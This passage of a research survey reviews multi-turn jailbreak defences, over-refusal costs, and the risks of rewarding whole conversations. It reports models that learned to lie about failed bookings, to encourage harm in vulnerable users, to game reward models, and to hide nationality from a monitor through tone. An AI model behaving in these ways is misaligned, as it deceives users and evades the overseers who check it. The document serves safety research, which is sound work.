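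Ma and colleagues train on multi-turn conversations but reward only the last reply, which in their attacks responds to the request for harmful content. Before each reply, the model writes down what the user seems to want, then whether to comply or refuse. In one version, the model earns a reward of 1 if its last decision is "refuse" in a conversation built around a harmful goal, or "comply" in a harmless one, as long as it also writes a reply. This needs no judge, because the researchers already know which conversations they built around a harmful goal. In the other version, a safety classifier judges the reply itself, and the model may also redirect the user to something safer.

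The model writes its own earlier replies during this training, so covariate shift is less of a problem even though the reward is based on a single reply. Ma and colleagues also tried spreading the reward over every turn. The model became less safe, but it also refused fewer harmless requests. They attribute this to rewarding early turns, which are nearly always innocent.

### Whether single-turn safety training carried over

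Hu and colleagues tested 3-billion and 7-billion-parameter versions of Qwen2.5-VL. The table shows pass rates before and after their full training:

| Model | Test | Safety | Helpfulness |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3B | Single requests | 48.3% → 81.8% | 45.9% → 70.8% |
| 3B | Multi-turn | 12.6% → 55.6% | 27.1% → 70.3% |
| 7B | Single requests | 56.2% → 87.9% | 60.3% → 77.4% |
| 7B | Multi-turn | 24.7% → 64.9% | 46.5% → 72.4% |

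Multi-turn scores are lower partly because the test is stricter. A conversation passes on safety only if its replies average at least 2.8 on a scale from −3 to 3, so a single reply scoring 1 fails a six-reply conversation.

Earlier safety training on single requests carried over only partly. The most effective such method raised the 7B model's safety on single requests to 82.5%, close to Hu and colleagues' own result, but reached only 36.7% on multi-turn conversations. They also compared the two kinds of data directly on the 3B model:

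| Training | Multi-turn safety |
|---|---|
| None | 12.6% |
| Single-turn examples | 21.8% |
| Single-turn examples, then reinforcement learning | 17.1% |
| Multi-turn examples | 41.6% |
| Multi-turn examples, then reinforcement learning | 55.5% |

Imitating good answers in multi-turn conversations produced 29 of the 43 points gained, before any reward was used. Removing the special conversation reward from the last stage reduced the gain by about 4.5 points, and so did removing the adaptive attacker. In this experiment, the conversation histories mattered much more than the reward formula.

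The same process produced the training and test conversations, so the test attacks probably resemble those in training. On SafeMT, an independent benchmark, the 3B model's safety score rose less, from 42.3 to 67.0, and its helpfulness score rose from 18.5 to 43.9.

Zhu and colleagues also used SafeMT, with eight-turn conversations, twice the average length in their training data. Training reduced unsafe replies from Qwen2.5-VL-7B from 48.9% to 28.1%. GPT-4o rated the trained model above the original in 63% of decisive comparisons on helpfulness and 58% on harmlessness. Single-turn training also carried over in this case, as a version trained on single-turn preferences from the SPA-VL dataset had an unsafe rate of 30.9%, almost as low. But that version was much less useful than the original, winning only 33% of the comparisons on helpfulness.

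Ma and colleagues tested two text models on five sets of attacks. Training with the rule-based reward raised the average share of safe replies from 59.9% to 90.4% for Llama 3.1 8B and from 46.1% to 93.4% for Qwen3 8B. Training with the classifier as judge instead raised it to 92.9% and 87.6%, respectively. Asking the untrained models to assess the request and decide before answering produced much smaller gains, to at most 72%.

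Three of the five sets contained attack types absent from training. The hardest was a set of conversations written by human attackers, on which the trained models gave safe replies 58.5% to 75.2% of the time. All five sets used user messages fixed in advance, and Ma and colleagues acknowledge that they did not test attackers who adapt.

### Keeping single requests and changing the objective

Li and colleagues developed a theory of when single-turn safety training limits harm in a conversation, and also proposed a training method called TRACE. It trains on 400 harmful requests, each with a safe and an unsafe reply. Ordinary DPO on these pairs lowered the average success rate of multi-turn attacks on Llama 3.1 8B only from 59.9% to 58.9%, while TRACE lowered it to 27.1%.

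One part of TRACE decides which words of the safe reply matter most. Suppose the reply begins "I cannot help". TRACE compares two fixed models, the original and a copy with its tendency to refuse removed. The original is far more likely than the copy to write "cannot", but both might well start with "I". A method that looked at each word separately would therefore give "I" little weight, although it is the first step towards the refusal. TRACE passes some of the credit backwards:

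score of a word = its own difference between the models + 0.5 × score of the next word

If the differences are 0.2 for "I", 2.0 for "cannot" and 0.4 for "help", the scores are 1.3, 2.2 and 0.4. The opening word moves from last place to second. After some rescaling, words with higher scores count for more in training. The calculation is the same as discounting future rewards over a conversation, except that it only includes words up to the end of the reply.

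Another part of TRACE deals with the unsafe reply. It picks up to ten places where the model's probability of the unsafe wording has risen most, or fallen least, since training began. At each place, it tries to suppress the word in the example together with the model's current most likely words, because suppressing only the example's wording could still let the model give the same harmful answer in slightly different words. However, some of the alternatives may be harmless, and the method doesn't guarantee that every harmful one becomes less likely. A further penalty discourages updates that would change the model sharply, to preserve its other abilities.

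Li and colleagues tested five models against seven types of multi-turn attack, none of which the training data contained. Five of the seven adapted to the model's replies. An attack counted as successful if any reply in the conversation was harmful:

| Model | Untrained | Best earlier method | TRACE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 1B | 62.3% | 53.1% | 26.6% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 59.9% | 58.9% | 27.1% |
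| Qwen 3.5 9B | 56.4% | 49.9% | 27.3% |
| Qwen 3.5 27B | – | 42.8% | 29.5% |
| Qwen 3.6 27B | 47.1% | 54.7% | 34.4% |

TRACE's average is 28.98%. The paper compares this with 52.81% for previous methods, but that figure is the average for only one of them, W-DOOR. Taking the best earlier method for each model gives an average of 51.88%. Scores on two multiple-choice tests of knowledge and common sense fell by at most 1.23 points.

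Some of the comparison figures look like copying errors. The published results for the untrained Qwen 3.5 27B are identical to Llama's on all seven attacks, so the table above leaves them out. W-DOOR's results on Qwen 3.6 27B match its Llama results on six of the seven. Without Qwen 3.6 27B, the averages would be 27.6% for TRACE and 51.3% for W-DOOR, so the gap between them doesn't depend on the suspect figures. But the researchers ran a simplified version of W-DOOR on both 27B models, and the full version might have done better.

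The word weighting contributed most. Without it, attacks on Llama succeeded 50.4% of the time, compared with 34.9% without the suppression of unsafe wording. When TRACE weighted each word without looking ahead, attacks succeeded 43.6% of the time.

*Reasoning Structure Matters for Safety Alignment of Reasoning Models* (In, Kim and colleagues, 2026) also used single requests. It found that reasoning models, which write out their thinking before they answer, recognised harmful requests almost perfectly but often helped anyway. The researchers attribute this to a habit learned from mathematics and coding, where the model restates the problem and then solves it. They added a step between those two, in which the model judges whether the request is harmful and refuses if it is. The models learned this by imitating 1,000 single-turn examples, without preference training.

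Under one type of attack lasting up to eight turns, harmful results fell from 21 of 40 runs (52.5%) to 6 of 40 (15%), across ten tasks and four models. An earlier method, also trained on 1,000 single requests, had 9 harmful results in 40 runs, so the newer method's advantage could easily be chance. A few of the tasks, such as writing a profane rant about inflation, pose little danger. The result agrees with TRACE's but adds only a little evidence for it.

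Ma and colleagues' experiments support the idea that recognising harm isn't enough. When they removed the written decision from their method but kept the assessment of the user's intent, their Llama model became less safe on every test, and on the human-written attacks it did worse than the untrained model. Removing the assessment and keeping the decision reduced safety much less.

### The cost in needless refusals

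A model could pass any of these attack tests by refusing everything. Four of the five studies also counted how often the model refused harmless requests, usually with XSTest, a set of safe prompts that resemble unsafe ones:

| Training | Model | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ma and colleagues, rule | Llama 3.1 8B | 10.0% | 20.4% |
| Ma and colleagues, rule | Qwen3 8B | 7.2% | 26.4% |
| Ma and colleagues, classifier | Llama 3.1 8B | 10.0% | 21.6% |
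| Ma and colleagues, classifier | Qwen3 8B | 7.2% | 16.8% |
| TRACE | Llama 3.1 8B | 5.5% | 17.2% |
| In and colleagues | R1 1.5B | 2.0% | 69.6% |
| In and colleagues | R1 7B | 0% | 31.6% |
| In and colleagues | R1 8B | 0.4% | 14.0% |
| In and colleagues | R1 14B | 0.8% | 20.8% |
| In and colleagues | R1 32B | 0% | 11.2% |

Ma and colleagues describe the drawback as "somewhat higher over-refusal", which seems too mild. On a second set of harmless prompts, the version with the rule-based reward refused more than half, up from 30.0% for Llama and 15.6% for Qwen.

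Zhu and colleagues are the exception. On two other tests, their training lowered needless refusals by LLaVA-NeXT 7B, from 8.5% to 7.5% on one and from 17.0% to 12.8% on the other. They reported this for only one model, but it suggests multi-turn safety training doesn't have to make a model more reluctant to help. Hu and colleagues' main results include helpfulness scores but no separate count of refused harmless requests.

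Developers can adjust the balance between blocking attacks and answering safe prompts to some extent. A gentler setting of TRACE's penalty lowered needless refusals to 12.2%, and 31.3% of attacks succeeded. A stricter setting cut successful attacks to 23.6% but made the model refuse 47.5% of safe prompts. When In and colleagues tripled their data to 3,000 examples, needless refusals fell to 2.4% on both models they tried, and harmful answers to single requests did not increase. Their multi-turn test used the version trained on 1,000 examples, so it doesn't show whether the multi-turn gain holds with the larger dataset.

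These tests probably miss some unnecessary refusals, because XSTest consists of single prompts. Training against gradual attacks may make a model suspicious of harmless conversations that develop similarly. In one of Li and colleagues' examples, the model lists common criticisms of political leaders, then refuses to say which ones people most often direct at the current president. The judge recorded this as a failed attack. Similarly, In and colleagues praise their model for refusing to explain how people who self-harm justify it to themselves, after the user had asked about the psychology of self-harm. That user was building towards a harmful article, but a worried parent could ask the same two questions.

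### Whether the reward has to cover the conversation

Two of the studies tested Llama 3.1 8B on the same 537 human-written attack conversations. TRACE, trained on single requests, cut the attacks' success rate from 68% to 23%. Ma and colleagues' multi-turn training cut it from 62% to 42% with the rule and to 29% with the classifier. Needless refusals on XSTest rose by 10 to 12 percentage points in all three cases.

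The comparison is rough, since the studies used different judges. Li and colleagues tried different settings for TRACE on this model and report results on the same attacks, which may overstate how well it works. On the other hand, their test was stricter, because they counted a harmful reply at any turn, while Ma and colleagues judged only the last reply. At the least, training on single requests with a better objective can compete with training on multi-turn conversations.

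Much of the gain may therefore not require conversation-level reward. TRACE's reward-like signal never extends past the end of a reply. Ma and colleagues got large improvements while rewarding only the last reply, and most of Hu and colleagues' improvement came from imitating good multi-turn answers. But none of these studies trained the same model on the same conversations with each kind of reward, or combined TRACE's objective with multi-turn data.

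The attack tests also favour methods that work on one reply at a time, because they check for a reply that is harmful on its own. They wouldn't detect harm spread over individually acceptable replies, as in the influence campaign.

They often fail even against the attacks they do detect. TRACE roughly halved the success rate of multi-turn attacks, but more than a quarter still worked. The most persistent type used about 70 turns for each harmful goal and succeeded 54% of the time on average across the five models, and 77% of the time against Qwen 3.5 9B.

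## The risks of rewarding whole conversations

If a model's reward depends on how satisfied the user is at the end of a conversation, the model can increase its reward by serving the user better or by changing what the user believes or wants. In the dinner example, it could ask about diets and work out a menu that suits everyone. It could also open by persuading the user that guests hardly notice the food, after which the user would rate almost any menu well. Conversation-level training gives that opening credit for the later rating, while single-turn training does not.

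### Whose judgement counts

Most training methods assume that a person's preferences stay fixed. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024) works out what can happen when the AI system is able to change them.

In their main example, the system can show conspiracy theories to a man called Bob. Bob doesn't want to see them and values each showing at −100. But the first showing turns him into a conspiracy theorist, who values each showing at +100. Suppose the system is a chatbot that promotes conspiracy theories in three replies in a row. The score depends on which Bob is asked:

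| Judge | 1st reply | 2nd reply | 3rd reply | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bob as he was at the start | −100 | −100 | −100 | −300 |
| Bob as he is at the end | +100 | +100 | +100 | +300 |
| Bob as he is when each reply arrives | −100 | +100 | +100 | +100 |

If a neutral reply is worth 0 and Bob judges each reply as it arrives, converting him loses 100 over one reply, breaks even over two and gains 100 over three. Rewarding a longer span therefore makes the manipulation worthwhile. Carroll and colleagues prove a more general version for situations where a person has two possible sets of preferences and the change can't be reversed. If the person's average reward can be higher after the change than before it, the best policy over a long enough span causes the change.

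If Bob rates the chat at the end, training rewards the manipulation even when the chat has only one reply, because that reply has already persuaded him. An end-of-chat satisfaction score has this weakness. Standard RLHF may share it to some extent, since raters compare replies after reading them and a reply can influence the rater.

Using Bob's original preferences would solve his problem, but this approach can also hold people to preferences they would otherwise abandon. A therapy chatbot trained on what a patient wanted at the outset might keep encouraging unhealthy ways of thinking that the patient would otherwise have come to question. Following the original preferences can even lead to a change that the person later regrets. In another of the paper's examples, a man wants above all to be a poet but would hate the life once he had it. An assistant that serves this ambition makes him a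 poet and keeps him one even if he becomes miserable.

The numbers in Bob's example are not enough to determine which judge is right. The same numbers could describe a student who dreads mathematics until a good tutor changes their mind, and most people would approve of that influence.

Rewarding a shorter span isn't always safer. Clickbait gets clicks now but reduces trust later, so a recommender optimized only one step ahead will choose it, while one optimized over a longer span may not. Carroll and colleagues compared eight possible objectives and found that each either rewards undesirable influence in some situations or is too cautious to be useful. The most cautious objective lets the system act only if every version of the person would be at least as well off as with no system at all, which in Bob's case means doing nothing.

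### Manipulation learned from user feedback

Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, tested whether a chat model would learn to manipulate users for better ratings. They started with Llama 3 8B, which already had safety training. Language models played the users and rated each reply, and the researchers added up the ratings in each conversation. They then trained the chat model towards the conversations with the highest totals and away from those with the lowest, and repeated the process with fresh conversations.

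| Setting | Replies per conversation | What the model learned |
|---|---|---|
| Therapy-style chat | 1 | To encourage habits such as drug use or theft |
| Political questions | 1 | To agree strongly with even extreme views |
| Booking a ticket or table | 2 | To say a failed booking had succeeded, or to talk the user out of booking |
| Advice on a risky choice | 2 | To nudge the user towards it by leaving out the drawbacks |

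The last setting comes closest to Bob's case. After the first reply, the simulated user decided whether to take the risk, such as trying online gambling. If they did, they had a good experience, which could raise their later ratings. The model could therefore get higher ratings by changing what the user did. The researchers concede that this setup is unrealistic. In the therapy-style chats, the model learned harmful behaviour from single replies, so rewarding users' approval can cause trouble even when the reward covers only one reply.

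Most real users would probably not reward a chatbot for encouraging their addiction, so the researchers ran versions of the therapy setting in which only some users did. Even when these were just 2% of users, the model learned to recognise them from their background descriptions and encouraged harmful behaviour only with them. Standard tests of sycophancy and toxicity showed no difference between this model and the original.

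Two attempted remedies worked poorly. Mixing in ordinary safety data had little effect, even when it made up 75% of the training data. Using GPT-4o-mini to remove harmful conversations before training helped in some settings. In the booking setting, this filtering stopped the model from lying about failed bookings, but the model instead learned to steer users away from booking, which is harder to detect.

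The study doesn't show that longer conversations make manipulation worse. In exploratory runs with up to ten steps, training was unstable and harmful behaviour did not increase significantly. Williams and colleagues expected better training methods to change these results, but had no evidence yet. Their experiments also didn't involve real users.

In 2025, OpenAI withdrew a GPT-4o update whose sycophancy probably came partly from user ratings. More generally, Nishimura-Gasparian and McCarthy (2026) found in *Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models* that reinforcement learning for reasoning makes models more likely to exploit flaws in how a task is specified. Their test settings included customer service and sales.

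Researchers have continued to develop training on user feedback. In *The Era of Real-World Human Interaction*, Jin, Xu and colleagues (2025) trained models on real chats. One version used a reward model that took each user's long-term history into account. Their models followed instructions and adapted to individual users better. *Aligning Language Models from User Interactions* (2026) describes a method for learning from multi-turn chats without separate ratings. A detailed user history is the kind of information that the model in the 2024 experiment used to pick its targets, though neither result is evidence of manipulation.

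Warning users may not be enough to protect them. *Sycophantic Chatbots Cause Delusional Spiraling, Even in Ideal Bayesians* (2026) models perfectly rational users who suspect that a chatbot is sycophantic but don't know how much. In simulations, these users learned roughly how sycophantic the chatbot was, yet some still spiralled into false beliefs. Users quickly recognised an extremely sycophantic chatbot, so a moderately sycophantic one could be more dangerous. Real people may be easier or harder to mislead than these simulated users.

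Some researchers blame short-term rewards for the same harm. *Position* (2026), which argues for optimising language models for people's well-being, says that current training favours replies that feel supportive in the moment, even at the expense of longer-term outcomes. This is compatible with the argument about Bob. Rewarding a longer span could correct the problem if the developer measured how users fared, but could worsen it if the developer only added up approval from more moments.

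### Exploiting the reward model over several replies

A policy can also exploit a reward model that is not based on the user's own ratings. In *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Preference Reward Models with Evolving Penalties*, Baldo, Farinhas and colleagues (2026) reported this in both single-turn and multi-turn training. They trained a 35-billion-parameter Qwen3.5 model to act as a counsellor, using a reward model that had learned from clinical psychologists' preferences. They used MindEval, a separate benchmark of mental health conversations, to check whether the counselling was actually improving.

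In single-turn training, the reward model's score kept rising while the MindEval score improved and then fell. One reason was that the policy learned habits that the reward model scored highly. For example, the share of replies beginning with "Okay" grew from almost none to about 60%. This opening is harmless in a single reply, but a counsellor who uses it in most replies sounds mechanical.

Multi-turn training led to much the same outcome, even though the reward model had the policy's earlier replies as context and could have penalised the repetition. The researchers had the policy write up to four successive replies to a simulated patient. They scored each reply given the conversation so far, then used the average score to train the policy on all the replies. The reward model's score kept rising, while MindEval performance again improved and then declined. The policy also exploited many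 of the same patterns, such as asking several questions at once or ending with a choice between two options.

Their remedy, called Dynalize, adds penalties as new habits appear:

training reward = reward model's score − 0.5 × number of penalties triggered

Every five training steps, a large language model reads 32 of the policy's recent outputs and looks for suspicious patterns in the ones the reward model favours. It can propose one new penalty at a time. A smaller model checks every output against the current list of penalties, and a penalty leaves the list once no output triggers it. In multi-turn training, each penalty applies at most once per conversation, even if several replies show the same pattern.

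With these penalties, MindEval scores stayed high throughout multi-turn training. In single-turn training, the average score near the end was 3.84 with the penalties and 3.39 without them. The best score at any point was also higher, at 3.92 against 3.69. But the reward model scored the better counsellor slightly lower, at 0.92 against 1.00.

The researchers also tried to repair the reward model by adding about 15,000 comparisons that targeted the habits they had found. The policy exploited the new reward model too, mostly in different ways. This result supports changing the penalties during training instead of trying to remove every flaw beforehand. However, Dynalize can only respond to habits that already appear in the policy's outputs, and it may miss a strategy that looks different in every conversation.

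The multi-turn experiment rewarded an average of reply scores, so it didn't test a judge who gives a single verdict on the whole conversation. Such a judge might notice four replies that all begin with "Okay", but could have other weaknesses. The study shows that training over several turns doesn't by itself prevent reward hacking, but not that such training makes reward hacking worse.

### Short-sighted training as a safeguard

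Some AI safety researchers see an advantage in rewarding one step at a time, because the policy then has no incentive to set up a later payoff. Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025), in *MONA*, a paper from Google DeepMind, turned this idea into a training method. The name stands for "myopic optimization with non-myopic approval". The policy maximises only the reward for its current step, but an overseer includes in that reward a judgement of how useful the step will be later:

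reward for a step = immediate reward + overseer's approval of its likely future value

Suppose, with invented numbers, that these are the rewards for two ways of opening the dinner chat:

| Opening | Reward for the opening | Later reward | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ask about diets | 0.6 | 0.7 | 1.3 |
| Persuade the user that food hardly matters | 0.4 | 1.0 | 1.4 |

Ordinary reinforcement learning favours the persuasion because its total is higher. MONA compares only 0.6 with 0.4 and favours the question. The overseer only has to see more value in asking about diets, even if it doesn't recognise the persuasion as a trick.

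MONA is close to single-turn training with raters who think ahead, which Knox and colleagues analysed. It adds the condition that the overseer's approval must be based on a prediction, not on what actually happened after the step.

Farquhar and colleagues tested MONA in three artificial settings. In the first, a Gemini 1.5 Flash model wrote tests for a programming problem and then wrote code to pass them. The reward for the tests measured correctness but not thoroughness. With ordinary reinforcement learning, the model learned to write correct but trivially easy tests, and then wrote poor code that passed them. With MONA, it earned less measured reward but did better on a separate set of high-quality tests.

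In the second setting, the model rewrote a loan application to remove the applicant's nationality and then made a decision from the rewritten version alone. In the artificial data, nationality always predicted the correct decision, while cash flow predicted it only 70% of the time. A monitor penalised any mention of nationality. With ordinary reinforcement learning, the model learned to hide nationality in the tone of the rewritten application, describing the same finances more favourably for a Welsh applicant than for an English one. The MONA model's decisions were about as accurate as possible without using nationality.

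The third was a small grid world where a program was supposed to push one box into a hole. A camera ends the task when it detects a box going in, so a program that blocks the camera can score twice. *Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox* (Heath, 2026) reports that, in the original researchers' released data, ordinary reinforcement learning exploited the camera in 91.5% of runs and MONA in none. MONA completed the task as intended 99.9% of the time.

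These results depended on an overseer whose approval was good enough to guide the program. When Heath replaced the grid world's perfect overseer with one that had learned from examples, the program still never blocked the camera in the best run, but it did the task properly only 11.9% of the time and mostly failed to do anything useful. The runs had at most 3,072 training steps, compared with about a million in the original, so longer training might have helped. Farquhar and colleagues found that an overseer with some random errors could still work, although with larger errors the program had to look further ahead to do well.

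In a chat, the overseer would find it as hard as a human rater does to predict where a clarifying question will lead. If the overseer underrated such questions, later successes could not correct the mistake. *MICA* provides some evidence of what chat models lose when training gives less weight to later turns. In its emotional-support training, conversations became shorter when that weight was reduced, and results varied more than three times as much with the long-term part removed as with a moderate weight.

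Letting the overseer see what happens next would make its job easier but can bring the problem back. In the loan setting, Farquhar and colleagues tried basing approval on the decisions of a second, unchanging copy of the model. The model being trained learned to signal applicants' nationality to that copy through the tone of its summaries. CollabLLM and REFUEL also reward a reply for what follows it, which may make them better at recognising a useful question but gives up much of MONA's protection.

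MONA doesn't stop a model from gaining reward with one bad reply, so it can't prevent ordinary sycophancy. It removes only the reward's incentive for long-term plans, which a model could still pursue for other reasons. It may also rule out excellent strategies that the overseer doesn't understand. In January 2025, Farquhar and colleagues advised against using it on the systems of the time, because developers could probably still detect and fix reward hacking in them. They intended it for much more capable systems. Models have advanced a lot since then, so that advice may no longer hold for all of them.

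### Satisfied users and independent judges

Much of the danger in rewarding whole conversations comes from using the user's satisfaction as the reward. An independent judge, either a person outside the conversation or a model standing in for one, could instead assess whether the conversation served the user well. A judge with a fixed standard would score Bob's third conspiracy theory as low as his first, however much he had come to enjoy them. The policy would then gain nothing by changing Bob's tastes, unless the judge took his enthusiasm as evidence that the conversation had served him well.

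It is also harder for a model to tailor its replies to a paid rater than to a user. Williams and colleagues point out that the model usually knows nothing about the particular rater but may know a lot about the user. It can still learn what works on raters in general, however. The policy exploited the counselling reward model even though that reward model was based on psychologists' judgements rather than patients' ratings.

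An independent judge also needs facts that the conversation may not contain. If a chatbot says it has booked a flight, a judge who reads only the messages may be as easily fooled as the user. In Liang and colleagues' shopping study, customers' immediate satisfaction with the assistant trained on immediate feedback did not correlate significantly with the quality of their decisions. A judge would have learned much more by checking the booking system or the product's actual features than from the customers' reactions.

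Liang and colleagues therefore recommend judging with hindsight, while Farquhar and colleagues argue that foresight will be safer for future systems. The two groups are mainly concerned with different failures. An evaluator with hindsight can see that a claim about a product was false, which MONA's overseer would miss unless it checked the facts. An overseer using foresight gives no credit to a plan that works for reasons no overseer understands. For current chatbots, hindsight has more direct support, because participants in a simulated shopping task made better decisions with the assistant trained that way. The evidence for MONA comes from artificial tasks, and MONA's advantage should matter most when models can find strategies that people can't follow.

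Neither approach settles what standard an independent judge should use. A counselling chatbot is supposed to change how a patient thinks, so a developer can't penalise all influence. Carroll and colleagues note that treating one set of preferences as correct is a moral decision, and that serving those preferences can still lead a person away from them, as happened with the reluctant poet.
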